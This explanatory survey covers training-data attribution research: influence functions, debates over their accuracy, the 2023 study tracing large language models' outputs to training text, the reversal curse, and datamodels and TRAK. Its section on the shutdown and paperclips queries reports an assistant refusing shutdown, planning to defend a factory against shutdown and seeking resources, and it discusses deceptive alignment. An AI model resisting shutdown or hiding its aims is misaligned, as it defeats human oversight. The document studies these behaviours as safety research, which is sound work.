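# Juhan Bae's work on training-data attribution: its uses for AI safety and its limits

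## What influence functions estimate, and the dispute over their accuracy from 2017 to 2022

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. The behaviour under study is called the query, which for a language model is usually a prompt together with a completion. The quantity of interest is then the completion's probability or its loss, the error score that training reduces. Attribution matters when a model does something worrying, such as deceive a user, and someone wants to know whether the behaviour came from a handful of documents or from a broad pattern in the data. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, begins a list of research directions with the problem of efficiently finding the examples responsible for a surprising behaviour,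 so that researchers can then study the mechanism.

With Grosse, Juhan Bae has written much of the recent work on training-data attribution. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) redefined what influence functions, the main attribution technique, measure in neural networks. A 2023 study with Anthropic applied influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. In 2024, when Bae was at Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues) introduced a successor method called Source. The *Juhan Bae* entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists further attribution papers up to 2025.

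The direct way to measure a training example's contribution is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that example and seeing what changed. This takes one training run per example, which is impractical for a large model. An influence function is a formula that estimates the change without retraining. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

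### Deriving the formula

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N training examples. Training finds the parameters θ₀ that minimise J. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The best parameters become

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z to the training set, and setting it to −1/N takes z out.

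The next step is to follow this minimum as ε moves away from zero. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes, is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0 for every small ε. Differentiating that equation at ε = 0 gives H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

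dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

The gradient measures how the loss on training example z changes with each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts the gradient into an estimate of how far z shifts the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less.

It remains to carry the movement over to the query q. By the chain rule, the change in the query's loss is its gradient times the movement of the parameters. A lower loss means a more probable completion, so reversing the sign gives

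influence of z on q = ∇L(q, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

A positive value means more weight on z makes the completion more probable. Dividing by N gives the estimated effect of adding one copy of z. Everything in the formula comes from the model as it stands after training.

The formula can be checked by hand on a model with a single parameter θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising the average of ½(θ − x)². The minimum is at the mean, θ = 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Removing 10 means setting ε = −1/5, so the formula changes θ by −6/5 and predicts 2.8. The actual mean of the remaining four numbers is 2.5. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, and removing one of the five numbers also removes a fifth of that curvature. With a million examples, this particular error would be negligible.

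The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. With neural networks, the loss has many minima, training usually stops short of one, and the Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues (directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards). Practitioners therefore modify the formula. They add damping, a small positive number λ, to the diagonal of the curvature matrix so that it has an inverse. Many also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the model's outputs. Inverting such a matrix directly takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the parameter count, so they approximate the product H⁻¹∇L with iterative methods such as conjugate gradient or LiSSA.

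### The case that influence functions are fragile

Koh and Liang had shown that influence estimates agreed well with retraining on a convolutional network of about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked how far that result extended. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because a network for it is small enough that its Hessian can be computed exactly. They trained for 60,000 steps on the full dataset, then removed one training point at a time and trained for 7,500 more steps, starting each time from the trained parameters. For the test flower with the highest loss, they used rank correlation to compare the predicted and actual effects of the top 16.6 per cent of training points. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

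The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so the researchers had to add damping of 0.001 to invert it. Widening a one-layer network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, so they suspected that the first-order step in the derivation breaks down where the loss curves sharply.

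The accuracy of influence estimates varied on larger networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues took the 40 most influential training images for the test image with the highest loss and retrained with weight decay. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.87 for the small convolutional network, 0.51 for LeNet (44,000 parameters), 0.26 for ResNet-18 and 0.22 for ResNet-50. Correlations for the same networks were higher on the photographs of CIFAR-10, with 0.69 for LeNet and 0.36 for ResNet-50, and VGG13 scored higher without weight decay (0.73) than with it (0.63). In the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Correlations also dropped sharply for training images at the 30th percentile of influence, where the effects are small.

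On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But when Basu and colleagues trained the original ResNet-50 for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes that large can hide the effect of removing one image, so a low correlation with the results of retraining is weak evidence about the accuracy of the influence estimate. The team itself suggested removing groups of images instead.

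### Bae's reply: five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues accepted that influence estimates match retraining results poorly in neural networks, and they split the mismatch into five parts. They call three of the parts gaps, because each is a difference between two legitimate questions, and they call the other two errors.

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from a fresh initialisation and retraining from the parameters already found. When a network has many minima, the two can end in different places.
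- The proximity gap comes from damping, which is mathematically the same as a penalty on moving far from the trained parameters. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early. Retraining then mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of training for longer.
- Linearization error is the cost of replacing the true response with a straight line.
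- Solver error is the cost of inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

Estimating the mean of five numbers illustrates why non-convergence matters. Suppose training stopped at 3, before reaching the mean of 4. Retraining without the 10 then moves the estimate from 3 to 2.5, an apparent effect of −0.5. But further training on all five numbers would have raised the estimate to 4. The effect of deleting the 10 is therefore −1.5, and comparing with the unfinished estimate misses most of it.

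To obtain a target free of the three gaps, Bae and colleagues defined the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Write θₛ for the trained parameters, converged or not, and f(θ, x) for the model's output on input x. The PBRF is

the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²,

with ε = −1/N when z is to go. The first term replaces the training loss. D is the Bregman divergence, which takes the loss at the new output and subtracts both the loss at the old output and the straight-line prediction of the change between them. It is zero when the outputs agree and otherwise never negative. For common losses it amounts to training on the model's own earlier predictions in place of the original labels, so the term holds the model to what it already predicts. The second term changes the weight of the one example. The third is damping, written openly as a penalty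 on distance. With ε at zero, θₛ is the minimum by construction, however early training stopped. Taking the first-order change in ε then yields exactly the damped Gauss-Newton formula that practitioners were computing anyway, which leaves linearization and solver error as the only possible sources of disagreement.

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), an autoencoder, convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer. In each setting they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. All five parts were small for logistic regression. The three gaps dominated for the neural networks, and the non-convergence gap was the largest in the transformer. On MNIST they also compared the predicted change in test loss with three references. Each table cell gives the Pearson correlation first and the rank correlation second.

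| Network | PBRF | Retraining from trained parameters | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The difference for ResNet-20, 0.81 against 0.09, is large enough to be credible even with a sample of 20, but the sample is too small to support finer distinctions. LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Its ordinary correlation of 0.93 is probably due largely to a few deletions with large effects, with the order of the rest much less certain. That uncertainty would matter to a user who wants a ranked list of suspect training examples.

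The near-zero correlations with retraining also need careful interpretation, because Bae and colleagues deleted examples at random, whereas Basu and colleagues mostly deleted those with the highest estimated influence. Deleting a random digit changes the model very little, so noise in retraining can easily hide the effect. This may partly explain why the rank correlation with warm-start retraining for VGG13 is −0.51 in one paper and 0.44 in the other, although the training set-ups also differed.

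### How much of the fragility the reply explains

The five-part account fits the ImageNet result well, since extra training alone changed the test losses there, but it fits the Iris result less well. Basu and colleagues retrained their Iris networks from the trained parameters, so the warm-start gap cannot explain the drop to 0.508. They reported training to convergence and used the exact Hessian, so non-convergence and solver error are unlikely to explain much of it either. The remaining candidates are damping, linearization and possibly retraining that was too short to converge. Basu and colleagues blamed linearization, because without weight decay the parameter changes from the formula differed widely in size from those that retraining produced. Bae and colleagues found linearization error to be minor, but their main experiments used other networks and did not include Iris, so this failure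 remains partly unexplained.

The two teams also disagree about depth. Basu and colleagues attributed much of the inaccuracy to it, while Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. Their findings on width may not conflict. Bae and colleagues found that linearization error shrinks as a network gets wider, which could be true even if overall agreement with retraining gets worse. The teams also used different measurements. Basu and colleagues compared the order of effects on a single test point, while Bae and colleagues measured the average distance between model outputs over the training set. Both found that weight decay helps, apart from the exceptions on CIFAR-10.

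In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random initialisations. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the rank correlation, and attributed the earlier finding to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. This weakens the claim about size but does not refute it, because a non-significant result does not rule out an effect and the experiment was not an exact repeat. They retrained only the top layer and removed the 40 training points with the highest loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too saw agreement fall steeply as networks grew.

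Epifano and colleagues' objections to the test itself are stronger. They showed two comparisons with rank correlations of about 0.85. In one, the estimates track the true changes up to a scale factor, while in the other they deviate badly. They also plotted the test loss during retraining. On Iris it settles smoothly, but on MNIST it jumps, a sign that the network has left the minimum around which the formula was valid. They concluded that the evidence for fragility is unsound, but this does not show that the estimates are right.

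### Whether the PBRF is the right standard

Bae and colleagues derived the PBRF by asking what the patched formula approximates to first order, so a high correlation with it shows only that the linear approximation and the solver work. It doesn't show that the PBRF is the right quantity to estimate. In that sense the reply openly redefines success. The defence is that the usual uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, never needed exact retraining. That holds for a user who wants leads to check by other means. But whether a model would still deceive people if it had never seen certain documents is a question about retraining, and the PBRF holds nearly all the model's other predictions in place.

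The PBRF has nonetheless become a working reference. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, score their estimates of group effects against it rather than against retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) relies on it to justify damped estimates, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a response to the poor practical performance of the original formula. It is a sensible choice for comparing two solvers or two curvature approximations, because it isolates the component being tested. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, draw a more critical conclusion from the paper that introduced the PBRF: the standard repairs move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect that people take it to measure.

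Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) proposed a rival standard in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They object that the PBRF uses an unusual objective tailored to influence functions. They instead train the finished model further, once on the full dataset and once without the example. The model's sensitivity to that example is the difference between the two outcomes, averaged over many random orderings of the data. Subtracting the full-data run cancels the effect of extra training. In the example of the mean stopped at 3, further training to convergence gives the correct change of −1.5 for removing 10. The PBRF without damping gives −1.75, because it treats 3 as the optimum, and 10 is further from 3 than from 4.

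Wei and colleagues tested eight attribution methods against this standard on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a text-sentiment task, averaging over 100 random seeds. Plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, often agreed best with the standard at first, but its agreement declined with further training. Influence functions with iterative solvers had steadier agreement but never matched gradient similarity's best scores. EK-FAC, the compact curvature approximation used in the 2023 language-model study, scored higher than the LiSSA solver on some datasets and lower on others. Every method scored much lower on images and text than on tabular data.

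This result counts somewhat against the 2022 reply. Further training starts from the trained parameters and corrects for unfinished training, which largely removes two of Bae's three gaps, yet the match is still mediocre. Part of the mismatch comes from noise in the reference, since agreement rose with the number of seeds. Further training also measures only how sensitive the finished model is to an example, which Wei and colleagues explicitly distinguish from how much the example contributed during training.

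Leave-one-out retraining has also become less accepted as a standard. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) report in *f-INE* that the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), including Grosse, propose predicting how the distribution of possible models shifts when the data change. In that setting, they derive influence functions as a limit of unrolling (differentiating through the training steps) without assuming a convex loss. This justifies the formula better than the 1970s derivation does, but as a statement about many training runs rather than about one particular model.

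Bae's later papers describe limits of influence functions beyond those in his work on the PBRF. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), Bae and his co-authors write that influence functions may struggle with models that have not converged. In the 2024 paper on Source, Bae and colleagues make a broader criticism: influence functions ignore that many solutions can fit the same data and that the optimiser tends to reach some of them rather than others. They also criticise the technique for ignoring training in several stages, which nearly every modern language model goes through.

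## The 2023 study of language models with up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions to models with at most about 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion. Their work began from a safety question about why a language model might ask a user not to shut it down. The model may be repeating a passage from its training data, imitating in new words the way AIs talk in fiction, or making the request because it has inferred that a shutdown would keep it from some goal. The reply looks the same in each case, but developers would need to respond differently.

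Influential training text can help distinguish between these explanations. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a short summary of the study, if a model splices together training passages, the influential sequences should express thoughts nearly identical to those in its reply. Sequences that share only a theme with the reply would suggest that the model has learned more abstract concepts. Under the planning explanation, Grosse and colleagues expected to find influential text about complex plans.

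Collecting more outputs is of limited help in explaining a model's behaviour, because many different internal processes could produce any particular output. The extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model whose aims conflict with human values deliberately gives answers that seem unthreatening and only moderately intelligent. The team thought this very unlikely in the models of 2023 but hard to rule out directly. Mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of circuits inside a network, examines internal processes directly, but researchers had mostly applied it to small, simplified networks. Attribution works down from a large model's behaviour towards its causes, and the team hoped it would eventually connect with interpretability research working up from circuits.

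### How the search works

The team began by fitting EK-FAC, their approximation Ĝ to the Gauss-Newton Hessian, once for each model. For each query they then computed the gradient of the completion's log-probability and multiplied it by the inverse of the damped approximation, a step known as preconditioning:

v = (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹ ∇ log p(completion | prompt, θₛ).

The influence of a training sequence z is −vᵀ∇L(z, θₛ), the negative dot product of v and the sequence's gradient. The sign is negative because L is a loss. Preconditioning the queries rather than the training sequences saves a lot of computation, since there are dozens of queries and millions of sequences.

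EK-FAC builds on an older method, K-FAC, which approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian using much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 16 trillion entries. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, a weight's gradient on one token is the product of the activation entering the weight and the gradient at the output it feeds. K-FAC treats these two factors as statistically independent, so it needs only a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix A, which holds the average products of pairs of activations, and a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix S, which holds the same for output gradients. The Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S, replaces the layer's full matrix. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so K-FAC has to invert only the two small matrices.

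The independence assumption can fail badly. Suppose a single weight has an activation of 1 and an output gradient of 3 on half the tokens, and the reverse on the other half. The weight's gradient is always 3, so the curvature, which here is the average squared gradient, is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average squares of the two factors, 5 and 5, and gets 25. The eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC keeps the directions (eigenvectors) that A and S supply but measures the average squared gradient along each direction from data, which gives the correct 9. This requires one extra number per weight. Damping adds λ to each of these numbers, and the team set λ to a tenth of the numbers' average in each layer.

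Bae and his colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also split each of the matrices A and S into two blocks to save memory, which slightly reduced accuracy.

### Searching the training data

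Computing the inverse takes little compute with EK-FAC, but the training gradients are still needed. Computing them for the whole corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which was millions of dollars at the time, and a simple search would repeat that cost for every query.

The team first tried filtering by keywords with TF-IDF, a standard information-retrieval score that ranks documents by the tokens they share with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. Keeping only the top 10,000 sequences made the search computationally feasible, but it discarded text that resembled the query in meaning without sharing its wording. It also made queries hard to compare, since differences in their results could come from the filter rather than the model. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse called the approach unworkable because of this bias.

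As an alternative, the team batched queries. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so one pass over the training data can serve many queries if all the preconditioned query gradients fit in memory. Each query gradient contains one number for every parameter under study. To save memory, the team replaced each layer's gradient matrix with a rank-32 approximation, a sum of 32 products of a column and a row. For the 1,000-by-4,000 layer, this takes 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The influence scores hardly changed, and the team could run about 50 queries together.

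Grosse and colleagues still used the keyword filter to decide how far to search. They estimated from the shape of the influence distribution that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain ten as influential as the filter's top ten. They scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens at 512 tokens per sequence, which was only a fraction of the corpus.

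### How well the estimates were checked

The team compared their estimates with Bae's PBRF rather than with retraining. They began with small networks on two regression datasets and three image datasets, using 500 random training examples and ten different test examples for each. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, the older iterative solver, and both correlated better than a plain dot product of gradients. LiSSA reruns its solver for every query, whereas EK-FAC reuses one fit, so EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries.

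A similar comparison on a language model of 810 million parameters, with five queries, gave the same ordering. The reference was itself approximate, because the team could not be confident of solving the PBRF's optimisation problem accurately at that size. They also ranked 100,000 sequences by their estimated influence on the completion that inflation is measured by the Consumer Price Index. Of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences, 36 contained keywords from the query, compared with 10 of the plain dot product's top 50.

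The team did not repeat the PBRF comparison on the models of 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. The most interesting results come from the largest model, so they depend on the assumption that accuracy holds despite a 64-fold increase in size and the extra splitting of A and S.

### What the influential text looked like

Influence was concentrated in a small share of the data. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Individual sequences still had small effects. An influence of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence to the training data multiplies the probability of the whole completion by e, about 2.7. In the eight queries the team plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a probability increase of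 about 10 per cent. The team concluded that the model had learned these completions from many sequences.

The search found no clear instance of memorisation in the assistant's ordinary replies, which argues against simple copying. A control experiment showed that the search can detect plain memorisation. When the query was a famous passage, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina* or part of the Gettysburg Address, the top sequences always contained that passage. The search could still have missed subtler forms of memorisation.

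Larger models drew on text with a more abstract connection to the query. In the trade query, a user suggests that the assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" take turns getting their way, and the assistant refuses, warning of a race to the bottom. The leading example for the 810-million-parameter model was a comment about parody that happened to contain the phrase "a race to the bottom". The leading example for the 52-billion-parameter model was a discussion of how to design a cleaning robot's objectives so that it explores safely. The same change appeared with a school maths problem about selling hair clips, where the small model's example was a legal document about clips on a lift and the large model's examples worked through calculations.

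The team also translated two English queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English training sequences on the translated queries. The influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. In the talk, Grosse described it as equally strong across languages at 52 billion parameters.

The complete lists are less consistently relevant than the chosen examples. Grosse and colleagues paid annotators to describe the top six sequences for seven queries, and the annotators judged most of them relevant. But the large model's six for the trade query also included an article on emissions trading and a story about a slug. The larger model's results were not better for every query. For the completion that George Washington was the first US president, four of the small model's six sequences mentioned Washington, compared with two of the large model's six.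 The large model's top result was about *Doctor Who*.

Some of the small model's scores are also implausible. For a problem about a babysitter's wages, a text on German politics had an influence of 9.9. Taken literally, that score means one more copy of the text would make the completion about 20,000 times more probable. The team noticed that sequences whose influence was concentrated almost entirely on a few tokens often looked irrelevant, and generally left them out of the displayed examples. They did not establish whether such scores were errors. If some are correct, the displayed examples make the models' generalisation look more abstract than it is.

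### Word order and the reversal curse

The team made their best-supported discovery after noticing that the influential sequences for the Washington query all mentioned the first president before Washington's name. To test this pattern, they wrote synthetic training sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

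Similarly, in most of the most influential sequences for an English-to-Mandarin translation query, the English came first. The team report that reversing the order reduced influence by at least a factor of ten, but in their printed example it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030.

The researchers suggested that word order matters because a transformer uses its lower layers to represent the words it has already read and its upper layers to form its predictions. Training on a sentence that begins with Washington's name would therefore change how the model represents the name when reading it, but would leave the layers that predict the name largely unchanged. They added that influence functions describe small changes around the final weights, so full training might still teach a model to reverse facts.

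Experiments with actual training soon supported the finding. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious celebrities. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model supplied the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, it never supplied the right name, and assigned it no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33 per cent. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knew what the model's training data contained.

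Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They reduced it by also training on reversed text that kept names intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found near-zero accuracy on reversed questions with ordinary next-token training. When they trained models to restore hidden words instead, accuracy on the fictitious celebrities reached 86.4 per cent with one model and 45.0 per cent with another. It dropped to zero if the hidden words never included the name that answers the reversed question. Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. This broadly fits the 2023 explanation but does not test the claim about upper and lower layers.

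This is a rare case in which influence functions led to a successful prediction. Their scores suggested a general limit on what models learn, and later experiments that did not use influence functions found the same limit.

### The shutdown and paperclips queries

In the shutdown query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible. An early version of Anthropic's assistant had produced this reply.

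For the 810-million-parameter model, the ten most influential sequences are about subjects such as the Anglican church after the American Revolution, an Israeli coalition crisis, stock-market analysis and arsenic in Bangladeshi wells. They have almost nothing in common with the reply except short phrases such as "continue existing" and "as long as".

The list for the 52-billion-parameter model begins with a scene from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer Hal is sorry that the crew must leave. Hal does not resist shutdown in this scene, but a crew member suspects that it is lonely. The second item is a story about a man nearly dead from thirst in a desert, with no AI in it. Lower items include scripted chatbot replies about emotions, an alien deciding whether to let humans live, and a household AI that refuses to unlock the front door for its owner's own good. Three of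 the ten have no obvious connection with the query: a conversation between geometric shapes, a polemic about US counter-terrorism, and a story about a fraudulent truck sale.

In the paperclips query, the user asks for a plan to produce many paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent. The assistant proposes to build an automated factory, defend it against attempts to shut it down, and continue until resources run out. This closely follows the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI that harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal. The top sequence for the small model is little more than the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The large model's top five include a review of a computer game based on the thought experiment and an essay on why an AI with almost any goal would seek power. A third query, in which the assistant says it wants to become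 superintelligent and acquire resources, led to similar articles about AI risk.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating examples and descriptions of AI behaviour at an abstract level. They found no near-identical sentences, which the keyword filter should have caught. They also found no influential text about complex plans, but considered this only weak evidence against sophisticated planning, because a general planning ability might draw on so many examples that no single one would stand out. They still thought imitation was the simpler explanation and saw no need for another.

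### How far the inference to imitation holds

The absence of texts about complex plans is weaker evidence than the absence of copies. Tests on famous passages showed that the search can find memorised text, but the study had no equivalent test for planning. Nobody ran the search on a model known to plan to see what the influential text looked like.

Even for text that the search did find, a high influence score may not show what the model learned. One of the most influential articles for the superintelligence query explains that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. The article could have a high score whether the model learned from it to talk like an AI in an essay about risk or learned the argument and applied it.

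In the talk, Grosse mentions that asking the same question about staplers does not produce this sort of reply. This may be better evidence for imitation than the influence scores are, because an agent reasoning from a goal to the means of achieving it should treat staplers and paperclips alike, whereas a model imitating a famous thought experiment about paperclips would not. Grosse gives no figures, so this is an anecdote, but it would be easy to test properly.

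Of the limits that the team list, searching only a fraction of the corpus probably weakens the inference least. The 10 million unfiltered sequences should be fairly typical of the corpus, so they would miss important text about plans only if it were rare. Leaving out the attention layers matters more, because planning over several steps would presumably depend on moving information between tokens. The approximation also treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. As the team acknowledge, this means it cannot represent learning that requires several parameter matrices to change together, such as the formation of induction heads, the attention circuits that let a model copy earlier patterns. If planning depends on circuits of that kind, the method would tend to miss it and find imitation instead.

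The assistant that wrote the replies was also larger than any of the four models in the study, and the kind of text that was influential changed greatly between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The team said they did not know how far their conclusions applied to the full-sized model.

The most serious limit is that the researchers studied pretrained models, while the assistant had been fine-tuned. Their results concern how the pretrained model became able to produce such a reply, not why the finished assistant gave it rather than another. A pretrained model could have learned from science fiction to imitate a frightened AI, and fine-tuning could then have given the assistant a reason of its own to resist shutdown. Grosse says in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* that if language models ever scheme against people, it will probably be an unintended consequence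 of fine-tuning.

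## Datamodels, TRAK and Source: predicting the effect of retraining, 2022 to 2026

Influence functions estimate how a trained model responds to a small change in the weight of one training example. From 2022 onwards, researchers at MIT took on the harder task of predicting what a model would do if retrained on a different subset of the data. Retraining the model can test these predictions.

Noise can hide the effect of deleting a single example, so *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compares models trained on random subsets, each usually half the dataset. Its linear datamodeling score has become the usual measure in this line of work.

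### The linear datamodeling score

For one query, the calculation has five steps.

1. Use the attribution method to give every training example a score.
2. Draw random subsets of the training set.
3. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Train the model on each subset, several times with different random seeds, and average its output on the query.
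5. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the averaged outputs.

The final score is the average over many queries. Suppose a method gives four training examples A, B, C and D the scores 4, 1, 0 and −2.

| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 2.1 |
| A, C | 4 | 2.6 |
| B, C | 1 | 0.9 |
| C, D | −2 | 0.3 |

The method swaps the top two subsets but ranks the others correctly, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Only the order counts, so overestimating every effect a hundredfold would not lower the score.

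Adding up scores assumes that training examples act independently. If a dataset contains two copies of a document, removing either one may change nothing while removing both changes a lot, and individual scores can't express that. The test also requires training many models. Park and colleagues trained five on each of 100 subsets, or 500 for each dataset, which is too expensive for a language model that costs millions of dollars to train.

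### Datamodels

With enough training runs, it is possible to learn these predictions from retraining itself. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for small image classifiers. They trained a network on each of many random subsets and recorded its margin on every test image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. For each test image they then fitted a linear regression:

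predicted margin = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over the training examples i in the subset.

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of example i. The regression uses a penalty on weight size that pushes many weights to zero, because the team expected each prediction to depend on only some of the training examples.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each regression has 50,000 weights to estimate. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the dataset, at 17 seconds each on an A100 GPU, or about 59 days on a single GPU. The same networks are reused for every test image, so each new image requires only another regression.

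On new random halves of the training set, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with margins averaged over 100 trainings. This correlation pools all the test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others, whatever the training subset. The linear datamodeling score avoids this problem by ranking the subsets separately for each query.

The removal experiments are stronger evidence. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen in several ways, and compared the predicted change in margin with the actual change. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. They also estimated how few training images they would have to remove to make the network misclassify a given test image. For about half of 300 test images, the estimate was 250 or fewer, and retraining confirmed the estimates for over 90 per cent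 of the images.

A datamodel describes what a training procedure produces on average over random seeds. It doesn't explain why two networks trained on the same data differ, and no attribution to data could, since the data are the same. Someone investigating a strange reply from a single deployed model therefore has to consider that chance may be part of the cause.

### TRAK

TRAK aims to make the same predictions with far fewer training runs. It replaces the network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had good attribution formulas.

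Park and colleagues write the network's output on an example as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer, and approximate this output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are the network's own gradients. These have millions of entries, so the team multiply each one by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector φ, with 1,000 to 20,000 entries depending on the experiment. Random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which are what the regression depends on. The score of training example zᵢ for query q is

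φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ),

where Φ contains the projected gradients of all the training examples. Apart from the compression, this is an influence function with a Gauss-Newton Hessian. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives little weight to examples that the network already gets right with confidence. The last steps are to average over several networks, each trained on a different random half of the data, and in some tasks to set small scores to zero.

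The table gives the linear datamodeling score, the number of trained models and the time in minutes on one A100 GPU.

| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.27 (20 models, 20 min) | 0.20 (5,000 models, 2,500 min) | 0.04 (1 model, 20,000 min) |
| Question answering, BERT | 0.42 (10 models, 640 min) | 0.34 (20,000 models, 176,000 min) | 0.11 (1 model, 18,000 min) |
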